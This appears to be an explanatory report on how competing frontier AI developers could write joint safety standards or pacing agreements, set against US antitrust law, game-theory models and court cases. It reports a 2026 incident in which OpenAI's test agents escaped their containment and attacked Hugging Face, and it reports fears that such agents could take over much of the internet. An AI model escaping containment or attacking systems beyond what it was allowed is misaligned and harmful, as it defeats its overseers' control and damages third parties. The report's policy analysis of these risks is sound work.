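# Joint safety standards for frontier AI: competition law, government permission, and precedents in aviation, nuclear power and medicines

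## Why competitors would write safety rules together, and why the law objects

A joint safety standard is a written safety rule or test method that competing companies agree on and each apply. In artificial intelligence (AI), these companies are the frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability. Leaders of some of these companies also favour pacing agreements, under which developers would limit how fast they train, improve or release more capable models. Both kinds of agreement fall under antitrust law, also known as competition law, which prohibits agreements and conduct that restrain competition. By October 2026, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from that law, as Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

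California law also defines the term frontier developer. SB 53 applies it to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) with more than 10^26 computational operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes a further class of large frontier developers, with annual gross revenues above $500 million. The computing threshold measures the computation used in training, not the model's capabilities, so a company with an unusually efficient method could build a model as capable as the leading ones and stay outside the statute. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, according to the National Law Review.

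The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also has a formal definition of a standard. According to HL7 UK, ISO defines it as a document that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body. Two rival developers that agreed on a common test of whether a model helps people build biological weapons would have a joint safety standard even without that approval. ISO's definition does not make standards compulsory. HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from the Croatian standards institute, classes standards, codes of practice and regulations as "normative documents", which can contain the same words but differ in whose authority backs them.

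### Four tasks

Any arrangement for safety rules has to assign four tasks: writing the rules, making them binding, checking whether companies comply, and punishing those that do not. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who list written requirements, monitoring and penalties as the conventional tools of a regulator. Making a rule binding is a separate task because whoever writes it often cannot oblige anyone to follow it.

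| Arrangement | Writes the rule | Makes it binding | Checks compliance | Punishes breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code | Companies, sometimes with government | Nobody | Companies, or auditors they hire | Nobody, apart from customers and the press |
| Private standard cited in law | Companies or a standards body | Government | Government, or inspectors it accepts | Government |
| Supervised self-regulatory body | Industry body | Industry body, with government backing | Industry body, under supervision | Industry body, under supervision |
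| Direct regulation | Government | Government | Government | Government |

Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary code, on 29 September 2026. According to Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), it commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits but sets no penalties. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) finds that any voluntary code protects the public only as well as its least careful participant does, and that nobody can enforce it.

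A government can fix the second fault without writing the standard itself. An agency can cite a privately written standard in a regulation, which lawyers call incorporation by reference, and anyone who breaches the standard then breaks the law. Courts sometimes give private standards a looser kind of legal force. Brookings gives the example of the American Medical Association, which sets standards for doctors. Whether a doctor followed them becomes a key question when a court decides on liability.

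A supervised self-regulatory body leaves more of the daily work with the industry. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority applies an industry-developed code to parts of the financial industry, under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The industry-led North American Electric Reliability Corporation sets policies to prevent blackouts, under the oversight of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The supervisor seems to matter a good deal. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares the US chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, with the nuclear industry's inspection institute. Most observers rate the nuclear institute as more successful. The paper suggests that it does better because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions.

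A law can fit more than one row of the table. SB 53 requires developers to write governance frameworks and report safety incidents, so the state makes the duty binding while the developers write much of the content.

### A game between two companies

Careful development costs money and, more importantly, takes time. Askell and colleagues argue that the market only partly compensates developers for this, because customers cannot evaluate the safety of a complex model and much of the harm from a failure would fall on people who never bought the product. If being first is also valuable, a developer that reduces its testing gets ahead of its rivals, which gives them a reason to reduce theirs.

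A simple game describes the incentive precisely. Companies A and B each choose whether to take care or cut corners, without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers are units of profit after subtracting each company's own expected losses from accidents, with A's profit first.

| | B takes care | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cuts corners** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

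If B takes care, A gets 3 from taking care and 4 from cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets 1 from taking care and 2 from cutting corners. A therefore gains 1 by cutting corners whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both cut corners and get 2 each, when both could have had 3 by taking care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the July 2026 Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to AI developers.

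With these numbers, A does better by cutting corners however much it trusts B. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B taking care. A expects 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* from care and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p* from cutting corners, which is 1 more whatever *p* is. If customers punished a lone offender enough to reduce the 4 to 2.5, A would expect 2 + 0.5*p* from cutting corners, and care would be the better choice once *p* exceeded two thirds. That problem would be easier to solve, because the companies would only need to reassure each other.

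With the original numbers, the companies need a penalty, *f*, that each pays whenever it cuts corners. The 4 becomes 4 − *f* and the 2 becomes 2 − *f*, so if *f* is greater than 1, each company earns more by taking care, whatever the other does. At a penalty of 1.5, A earns 3 by taking care and 2.5 by cutting corners if B is careful, and 1 or 0.5 if B is not. Both companies therefore take care and earn 3, and neither pays the penalty. Weaker checking requires a larger fine, because the penalty must exceed 1 on average. If inspectors catch only one offence in four, the fine must be above 4.

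A company that imposed the penalty on itself alone would get 1 while its rival got 4. Each company therefore wants the rule only if it also covers the other, which is the argument for writing it together. The same problem arises in Gan's model of three competing developers. When one slows to the pace that would suit the group, the others slow only part of the way to that pace.

The model also separates safety effort from speed. Its "takeoff period" runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing developers get through it in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Requiring each of them to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety research, up from 5 percent, lowers the probability to 53.6 percent. A common limit on capability research lowers it to 4.1 percent and lengthens the period to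 69 months. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as a scenario, not an estimate, so the sizes of these effects deserve little weight and their order matters more. On these assumptions, a joint safety standard that doesn't limit speed provides a minor part of the benefit. Most of it comes from a pacing agreement, which is harder to defend under antitrust law.

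AI development may not be a prisoner's dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players get 2 each per round if both act unsafely and 1 each if both act safely, so they have no shared interest in safety within a single round. They can have one over the whole race only because unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything by the end. Over the race, a safe pair can expect 59 each and an unsafe pair 68 each multiplied by the chance of surviving, so the safe pair does better only if the risk is above roughly 13 percent. Developers who think the danger is below a threshold like this would have no reason of their own to sign a joint standard, and two developers can easily disagree about whether the danger is above or below it.

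Repeated interaction can make restraint more likely than the one-shot game suggests. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If either firm gets ahead of that knowledge, it exposes both to a disaster that would end their profits. When the hazard is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels either racing or mutual restraint can be stable, and at high levels constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. So firms that face a large enough common danger might hold back without any outside penalty. This result depends on each firm seeing what the other has built. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, so someone would still have to check what each firm has developed.

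Other industries, such as drug-making, also reward speed, but their safety has not generally collapsed. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and market pressure already make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. In the terms of the game, those industries already have a penalty above 1, and that penalty need not come from an agreement between competitors.

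### The same numbers describe a cartel

Suppose two producers agree to keep their prices high. If both keep to the agreement, they earn 3 each. If one secretly undercuts the other, it takes the other's customers and earns 4, while the other earns 1. If both undercut, they earn 2 each. These are the same payoffs as in the safety game, and the same remedy works for the members. A penalty above 1 for undercutting, with regular audits to detect it, holds the cartel together.

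The two cases differ in their effect on people the table leaves out. A company that breaks a price-fixing agreement lowers prices for customers, while one that breaks a safety agreement may expose the public to more risk. Askell and colleagues make the same comparison, noting that a price war is a collective action problem for companies but mostly benefits consumers, and that antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from solving that problem.

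A court cannot tell that difference from the agreement's wording alone. For example, a clause might bar each party from releasing a new model until it has passed a given test, with an auditor to inspect each party and fines for violators. If the test catches dangerous models, the delay protects outsiders. If the models were harmless, customers have waited longer for better products while the members saved on research and kept selling the old ones. To decide which has happened, the court needs facts about how dangerous the models are, whether the test detects the danger, and whether a narrower rule would have worked as well. It may also find that the same clause both protects outsiders and harms customers. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that pacing agreements in particular can look like agreements between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation.

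In Gan's model, the coordinated pace maximises the developers' joint payoff, which excludes both the benefit to customers and the losses a catastrophe would cause outside the companies. Developers acting in good faith could therefore still agree on a pace too slow for their customers or too fast for everyone else. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of contributors whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

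The basic US prohibition is the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints but treat price fixing, market division and bid rigging as almost always illegal, with no justification allowed. The Justice Department and the FTC enforce federal antitrust law, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. State attorneys general and private parties can also sue. Private parties bring most antitrust suits and can claim triple damages.

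If the government writes the rule, much of this difficulty disappears. Developers that pause because a law requires it do not violate antitrust law, as Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. But regulators know less about the models than the companies that build them, so they rely on those companies for expertise, which gives the companies a chance to shape the rules. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which rules serve the regulated companies at the public's expense. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers capture more likely where technology moves fast, industry knows much more than its regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources, and it counts AI among the prime examples. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had a similar worry about the developers' 2026 request. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like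 moat-digging," he told an audience in Washington, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

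## What frontier developers already do together and what they have asked for

The developers' requests range from using the same safety tests to training new models more slowly, and some would be much harder to defend under antitrust law than others. Suppose several developers fear a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The table shows five types of agreement they could reach, starting with the one that raises the fewest legal problems.

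| Type | What the developers would agree | What each would still decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Common test methods | To ask every new model the same questions about pathogens | What to do about the score |
| 2. Sharing of incidents and threats | To tell each other when a user gets past a model's safeguards | How to respond |
| 3. Common minimum safeguards before release | To release no high-scoring model without a filter on its answers | When to train and release, and any protection beyond the filter |
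| 4. Joint refusal to deal | To sell no computing power to a developer that will not use the filter | Its own products and speed, but not its customers |
| 5. Pacing agreement | To train no more capable model until the filter works reliably | Prices and features, but not when to build the next model |

The legal difficulty rises mainly because the developers give up more of the decisions that competitors normally make separately. A joint refusal to deal also hurts a company outside the agreement. The order is approximate, since two developers that exchanged detailed plans for unreleased models could face more legal trouble than two that agreed on an inexpensive filter.

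*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists six forms of direct cooperation: joint testing, incident sharing, exchange of safety methods, pooled computing power, pauses in development, and technical standards. Most fit the table, but pooled computing power does not, because it is a shared resource rather than a rule. Felstead's list does not include refusing to deal with other companies.

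### Common test methods

The best-known body for cooperation between frontier developers is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes briefs and technical reports on topics such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and setting risk thresholds. Each member decides whether to follow this guidance, so a test in one of the reports becomes a joint safety standard only if the members agree to use it.

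In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published their results in August. Both companies had first relaxed some of the safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, behaved about as well as Anthropic's models or better. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in its tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more mistakes.

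Outsiders who knew the technology well checked each company's models. But each company used its own tests, so the exercise didn't create a common test method. To create one, the two companies would have to agree on the questions, the scoring and how much help a model gets during the test, and then apply the same procedure to their own models.

Felstead suggests the companies may have limited themselves to released models because they feared that work on unreleased ones would attract regulators. Commercial secrecy could explain this equally well. Thezvi's blog post *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* finds that developers have since withheld full access even from outside evaluators they had invited, partly to protect intellectual property. If secrecy is the main obstacle, clearer antitrust rules alone would not lead rivals to test each other's unreleased models.

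### Sharing of incidents and threats

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in models, threats such as attempts to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could endanger the public. The first two kinds of information are relatively easy to separate from competition, because a developer that warns its rivals about a new way to defeat safety filters reveals little about its next product. But if it reports that an unreleased model has developed a dangerous capability, its rivals also learn how far its research has got. They could use that information to protect the public or to adjust their own release dates.

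An incident in July 2026 gave developers a strong reason to share more. During an internal test, OpenAI's models escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. According to Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents escaped and hundreds of them took part in the attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He wants every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had been its own, which they can do only if they know in some detail what went wrong.

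Some of this exchange is probably taking place. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in mid-September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on AI safety for several weeks. Antitrust experts cited by The Indian Express thought that existing law left room for such work, and several pointed to an earlier statement by the US antitrust authorities that companies may share information on cybersecurity. Developers can rely on that statement most when they share warnings about attacks, and less when they want to tell rivals what their next models can do.

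### Common minimum safeguards before release

Frontier developers mostly set their own conditions for release. If a model reaches the "critical" risk level in OpenAI's safety policy, for example, the company has promised to stop development until its controls are stronger, as Nolan describes. Anthropic has its own policy and a separate framework that it wrote to comply with SB 53.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks and define the level of risk they considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Each company chooses its own level, so two companies can keep the same promise while protecting the public to very different degrees. Under an agreement on minimum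 safeguards, the companies would have to choose the level together.

Holland & Knight describes one form such an agreement could take, which it calls a capability checkpoint. For example, a model that could exploit software vulnerabilities at a given success rate would have to pass specified safety certifications before "further development or deployment". A checkpoint before deployment is a minimum safeguard, and a developer that hasn't passed it can keep training better models. A checkpoint before further development stops training too, which makes it a pacing agreement.

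### Joint refusal to deal with companies that do not comply

A voluntary standard does not bind a developer that declines to join, but the members could put pressure on that developer by agreeing not to trade with it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, rent computing power to other AI developers. If they agreed to withhold it from any company that rejected a safety standard, they could make the standard nearly compulsory without any law. A milder option would be to share threat warnings only with companies that comply.

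The same power would let established companies shut out a new competitor on the ground that it is unsafe, so any such agreement would need someone other than the members to judge who complies. Amodei proposed no refusal to deal in either his three steps from September or his five principles from November. He would instead use legislation to bring in unwilling developers.

### Pacing agreements

OpenAI made a conditional promise of this kind long before 2026. Its charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead notes that a promise to stop competing might count as one company's own decision, without the agreement that antitrust law requires. Assistance would presumably involve an agreement, because the other project would have to accept it. He also doubts that the clause will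 ever take effect, since the charter does not define which projects qualify or what "close" means.

Companies have also slowed down on their own. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face incident, according to Holland & Knight. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, of its next advanced model from November 2026 to January 2027. Both companies presented these as their own decisions. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) reports that four subscribers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company), alleging a wider agreement to slow down.

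Amodei has suggested that an explicit pacing agreement could limit the main inputs to AI development, such as the computing power used for training and the use of AI systems to improve other AI systems. These limits are easier to specify than a limit on capability, but a developer with more efficient methods could get round them, just as it could get round SB 53's computing threshold. Amodei concedes that they may be "gameable", according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express.

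Felstead describes a coordinated pause, in which a developer tells its rivals when one of its models fails a safety threshold and they all stop developing that type of model until they have dealt with the risk. This would remove one reason to hide a bad result, because the company that reported it would not fall behind. But a company that was already behind could report a failure in order to stop the leader, so an independent evaluator would have to confirm the failure before the others stopped. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause could be the most practical and useful safety measure available, but also that a court could readily treat it as a restriction on output.

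### June and July 2026: testing and tools

Amodei's first major request of 2026, made in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, was to regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. The proposal did not depend on cooperation between rivals. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would undergo mandatory testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other risks. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

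Either a government agency or private organisations could do the testing. If private organisations did it, the government would authorise and inspect them, and they would evaluate models "according to certain standards". Amodei did not specify in his list of proposals who would write those standards. This matters because developers that wrote the standards together could influence which models passed, even if independent testers ran the tests. A government agency that wrote the standards would still depend on the developers' expertise.

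Amodei also answered the objection that Anthropic had changed its mind. Until then the company had mainly supported disclosure laws such as SB 53. He argued that binding rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the real dangers, because nobody knew what form they would take. By 2026, he thought, the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model justified testing for specific risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarizes the company's accompanying framework, says that Congress should override state laws only if it passes a federal law at least as strong as that framework.

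Amodei welcomed President Trump's executive order on AI, Executive Order 14409, as an incremental step towards a greater role for government but wanted it to make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The order reportedly lets developers help set the thresholds for federal testing. If so, they can influence a common standard by advising the government, without first agreeing on one among themselves. That would reduce the antitrust problem but leave the risk of regulatory capture.

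On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan lists Amodei among the signatories, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party, but did not want a pause. The signatures show wide support among staff for having that option but don't commit their employers to using it.

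### September 2026: permission to coordinate

*Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that by September Google DeepMind and Anthropic were calling for industry-led safety standards in Europe. They argued that industry practices, alongside government oversight, could change quickly enough to deal with cybersecurity risks and could prevent a "race to the bottom". This seems to conflict with Anthropic's request for binding tests in the United States. One possible explanation is that the European Union already has a binding AI law, so companies there are arguing mainly over who fills in the details, while in the United States Anthropic was still asking for a federal law.

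Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He argued for slowing down because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet. He did not propose to halt training. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time for safety research. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of later models from the weaker ones available then.

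Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic committed itself to do at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step needs no agreement between competitors. The second combines common standards, the easiest type of cooperation, with pacing, the hardest. Amodei acknowledged that some of this step would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. In a footnote quoted by Holland & Knight, he said this support could be government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. The third step has four levels, which The New Indian Express describes as rising from a ban on AI-assisted biological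 weapons to a full pause.

The scope of the waiver is less clear than its description as "narrow" suggests. Amodei, as quoted by The Indian Express, wrote that the government would have to issue one for "certain kinds of safety conversations". Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, interprets this as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The New Indian Express interprets it as permission to agree on such limits, a much larger request. Competitors could discuss a limit with an official present and leave the decision to the government. If they set the limit themselves, the waiver would have to cover both their agreement and what they did to carry it out. Koenig goes further still, describing the industry's request as one for a broad exemption.

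Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the proposal within hours, according to Miller. But two days after the essay appeared, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation, according to Stan. The next day Lehane confirmed the talks with Anthropic and Google, and Bloomberg reported that he thought the three companies did not need a waiver to discuss safety.

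Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because conversations about test methods and past incidents raise few legal problems, while limits on pace raise serious ones. But a conversation about tests can easily turn into one about pace. If three developers compare results on a common test and all three models fail, the natural next question is whether to delay release. A company relying on Lehane's view would need to know at what point its staff have to stop talking.

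Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to rules "written by a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies, so he has a commercial interest too. But his objection applies even if every participant is sincere, because the companies that train the largest models could choose tests and safeguards that suit their own methods and budgets.

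### November 2026: pacing by law

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restated his second step as one in which democratic governments and industry "work together to govern the pace of AI". In the September version, companies did the coordinating. The difference may only be in how he summarized the step, because he had already written in September that the "most effective method of pacing is via regulation" (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*). His reason was that regulation also covers companies unwilling to cooperate. The November essay does, however, give far more detail on the legislative route.

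He outlined five principles for a federal law. InfoCom and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describe their content:

- **Risk assessment:** developers would assess the dangers of training a model and using it internally, as well as those of releasing it.
- **Testing and auditing:** government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests, and the authorities could block unsafe models.
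- **Embedded evaluators:** independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
- **Speed limits:** a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
- **Pacing:** the authorities could stop training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards.

Together these principles would put common safeguards and pacing into law, so developers could comply without an agreement among themselves or a waiver. Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had complied with the new rules. This makes the proposal less favourable to developers than an exemption combined with protection from lawsuits. In a passage quoted by thezvi, he wrote that "no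 one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

Anthropic's conduct fits that argument. It plans to try a 14-day waiting period after training an advanced model, at most a quarter of what Amodei wants the law to require. As in the game between two companies, a developer has reason to do less alone than it would accept under a rule for everyone. Anthropic gave up more by deciding to delay pretraining by at least six weeks. It said it would use the time to improve the model's security and alignment (how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend). It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety-related work, with more than 100 to follow.

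The proposal drew criticism for doing too little. thezvi doubts that risk assessments would restrain a company that wanted to evade them, and asks who would audit them and judge whether they were good enough. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, wants a permanent ban on AI systems too powerful for humans to control, Common Dreams reports. Amodei thinks stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build such systems first and because he believes companies can build them safely.

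Congress would have to pass any such law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and that their leaders have called for AI legislation, though the White House may resist it. Meanwhile, existing antitrust law applies to any agreement among the developers.

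## How US antitrust law judges a joint safety standard

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so a court must first decide whether the developers made one. It then chooses between two tests. Under the per se rule, it condemns certain kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, regardless of their effects. Under the rule of reason, it weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Defendants have many more arguments under the rule of reason, because they can dispute the harm, point to benefits and explain why a less restrictive agreement would not have worked.

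### Agreement or parallel conduct

A developer that delays a model on its own does not break section 1 of the Sherman Act, and neither does a rival that sees the delay and decides to wait too. Lawyers call this parallel conduct. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), companies have an agreement when they share a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", even if there is no contract, penalty or meeting.

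A written joint standard is an agreement among everyone who signs it, but looser arrangements are harder to classify. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) compares several versions of the coordinated pause proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers run little legal risk if each decides for itself under public pressure, and much more if they formally agree to pause. In an intermediate version, each developer would sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. He also notes that the commitments, notifications, verification and penalties that make a pause effective also prove that an agreement exists.

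Courts can infer an agreement from an invitation and the response to it. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two Texas cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors and asked them to make other cinemas charge a minimum ticket price. Each letter named all eight recipients, so each distributor knew the others had received the same request. Nobody could show that the distributors had discussed it with each other, but the Supreme Court still found an agreement among them because each had known that the plan called for joint action and had then taken part.

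An executive's public statement can also serve as an invitation. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so "in a verifiable manner". A plaintiff could call this an offer and a rival's public endorsement an acceptance. A public offer can still be unlawful. In 2006 the FTC charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, with inviting its only competitor to end a price war, because an executive had described the terms during a call with investors. The FTC relied on a separate statute, which private parties cannot enforce, so it did not need to show that the competitor had accepted. Private plaintiffs who sue under section 1 must also prove acceptance.

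*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) determines how much plaintiffs must say about an alleged agreement at the start of a case. Telephone and internet subscribers had sued the regional companies created by the breakup of the AT&T monopoly. They alleged that the companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories, and based this mainly on the fact that none had tried to enter. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed because a complaint must contain facts that, if true, make an agreement plausible and not merely possible. Each company had its own reasons for staying in its territory, so their behaviour did not suggest an agreement. The Court was also concerned that defendants may settle a weak case to avoid the cost of searching their files for the other side for years.

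The subscribers in *Twombly* had also quoted a chief executive telling a newspaper that competing in a neighbour's territory might make a quick dollar but that this "doesn't make it right". The Court noted that a judge could read the whole article, in which he also called the business model unsustainable. Context can therefore help a defendant whose executive has said something damaging. If an essay calls for a slowdown in one paragraph and for legislation in the next, a court can consider both.

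### The per se rule or the rule of reason

Once there is an agreement, the choice of test often decides the case. The per se rule threatens pacing agreements because it covers agreements to restrict output as well as agreements on price. Felstead cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn such restrictions without further inquiry. But the Court did not apply the per se rule to the NCAA, which governs US college sports and had limited how many football games could appear on television. Because colleges cannot play each other without some common rules, the Court examined the limit's effects before striking it down. Developers could ask for the same treatment, but the comparison is weak because they can build models without agreeing on anything.

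They would do better to show that the restriction supports a legitimate joint project. Lawyers call such a restriction ancillary, and Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm, uses this doctrine to separate lawful from unlawful collaborations between AI companies. For example, two developers that open a joint testing laboratory might agree that its staff will not tell either company's product teams what they learn. This restricts both companies, but the laboratory could hardly work without it. A promise to slow down that supports no joint project is a naked restraint, which falls under the per se rule. Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes agreeing to slow down together from funding safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. Courts look at substance as well as wording, so they would treat a "research venture" whose only real obligation was to wait as an agreement to pause.

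A naked restraint is per se illegal even if the people behind it have good intentions. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C. refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court applied the per se rule despite their argument that better pay would improve representation.

Courts usually judge product standards under the rule of reason, because a common standard can make products easier to compare or combine. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) wants the federal agencies to confirm that this applies to safety standards that are open and don't discriminate between companies. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, asks for the same treatment of standards and coordinated safety testing. Both groups generally favour light regulation, but the law firm Vinson &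 Elkins, whose views appear in Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about joint testing and sharing threat information. However, the firm considers the rule of reason a weak basis for defending a pacing agreement.

### What counts as harm

In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court divided the rule of reason into three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in a way that hurts consumers. The defendants must then show a benefit to competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could reasonably have achieved the benefit with less harm.

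A plaintiff can prove harm directly, through higher prices, lower output or worse products, or indirectly, by showing that the companies have market power and that the agreement is likely to harm competition. Companies with small market shares can rarely do much harm. Federal guidelines from 2000 therefore presumed that a collaboration was lawful under the rule of reason if its participants together held no more than 20 percent of any affected market. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in 2024. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, recommends restoring the presumption. The presumption would probably not protect an agreement among the leading frontier developers, whose combined share would exceed 20 percent on most definitions of the market.

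An agreement can also cause harm by withholding something customers want, even if prices stay the same. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dental insurers had asked for X-rays with patients' claims to check whether the treatment was necessary. A group of dentists formed a federation whose rules forbade members to send X-rays to insurers. Without this rule, some dentists would probably have cooperated to attract patients whose insurers wanted the X-rays. The Supreme Court unanimously held the rule unlawful under the rule of reason. It did not require a detailed study of the market, because insurers had in fact been unable to get X-rays in places where most dentists belonged to the federation.

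Unlike the dentists' rule, a joint AI standard that required developers to publish their test scores would give customers more information. If it also barred developers from publishing the results of any other test, it would start to resemble the dentists' rule.

The dentists argued that their rule protected patients, because insurers who looked only at X-rays might refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed. The Court replied that competitors could not decide for their customers that information was bad for them. It relied on a case from eight years earlier, in which engineers had made a broader argument about safety.

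### Which benefits count

The National Society of Professional Engineers had about 69,000 members in the 1970s. Its code of ethics forbade them to compete on price. A client had to choose an engineer before negotiating the fee, and could try another only if the negotiation failed. If a client insisted on comparing prices before choosing, the engineer had to withdraw.

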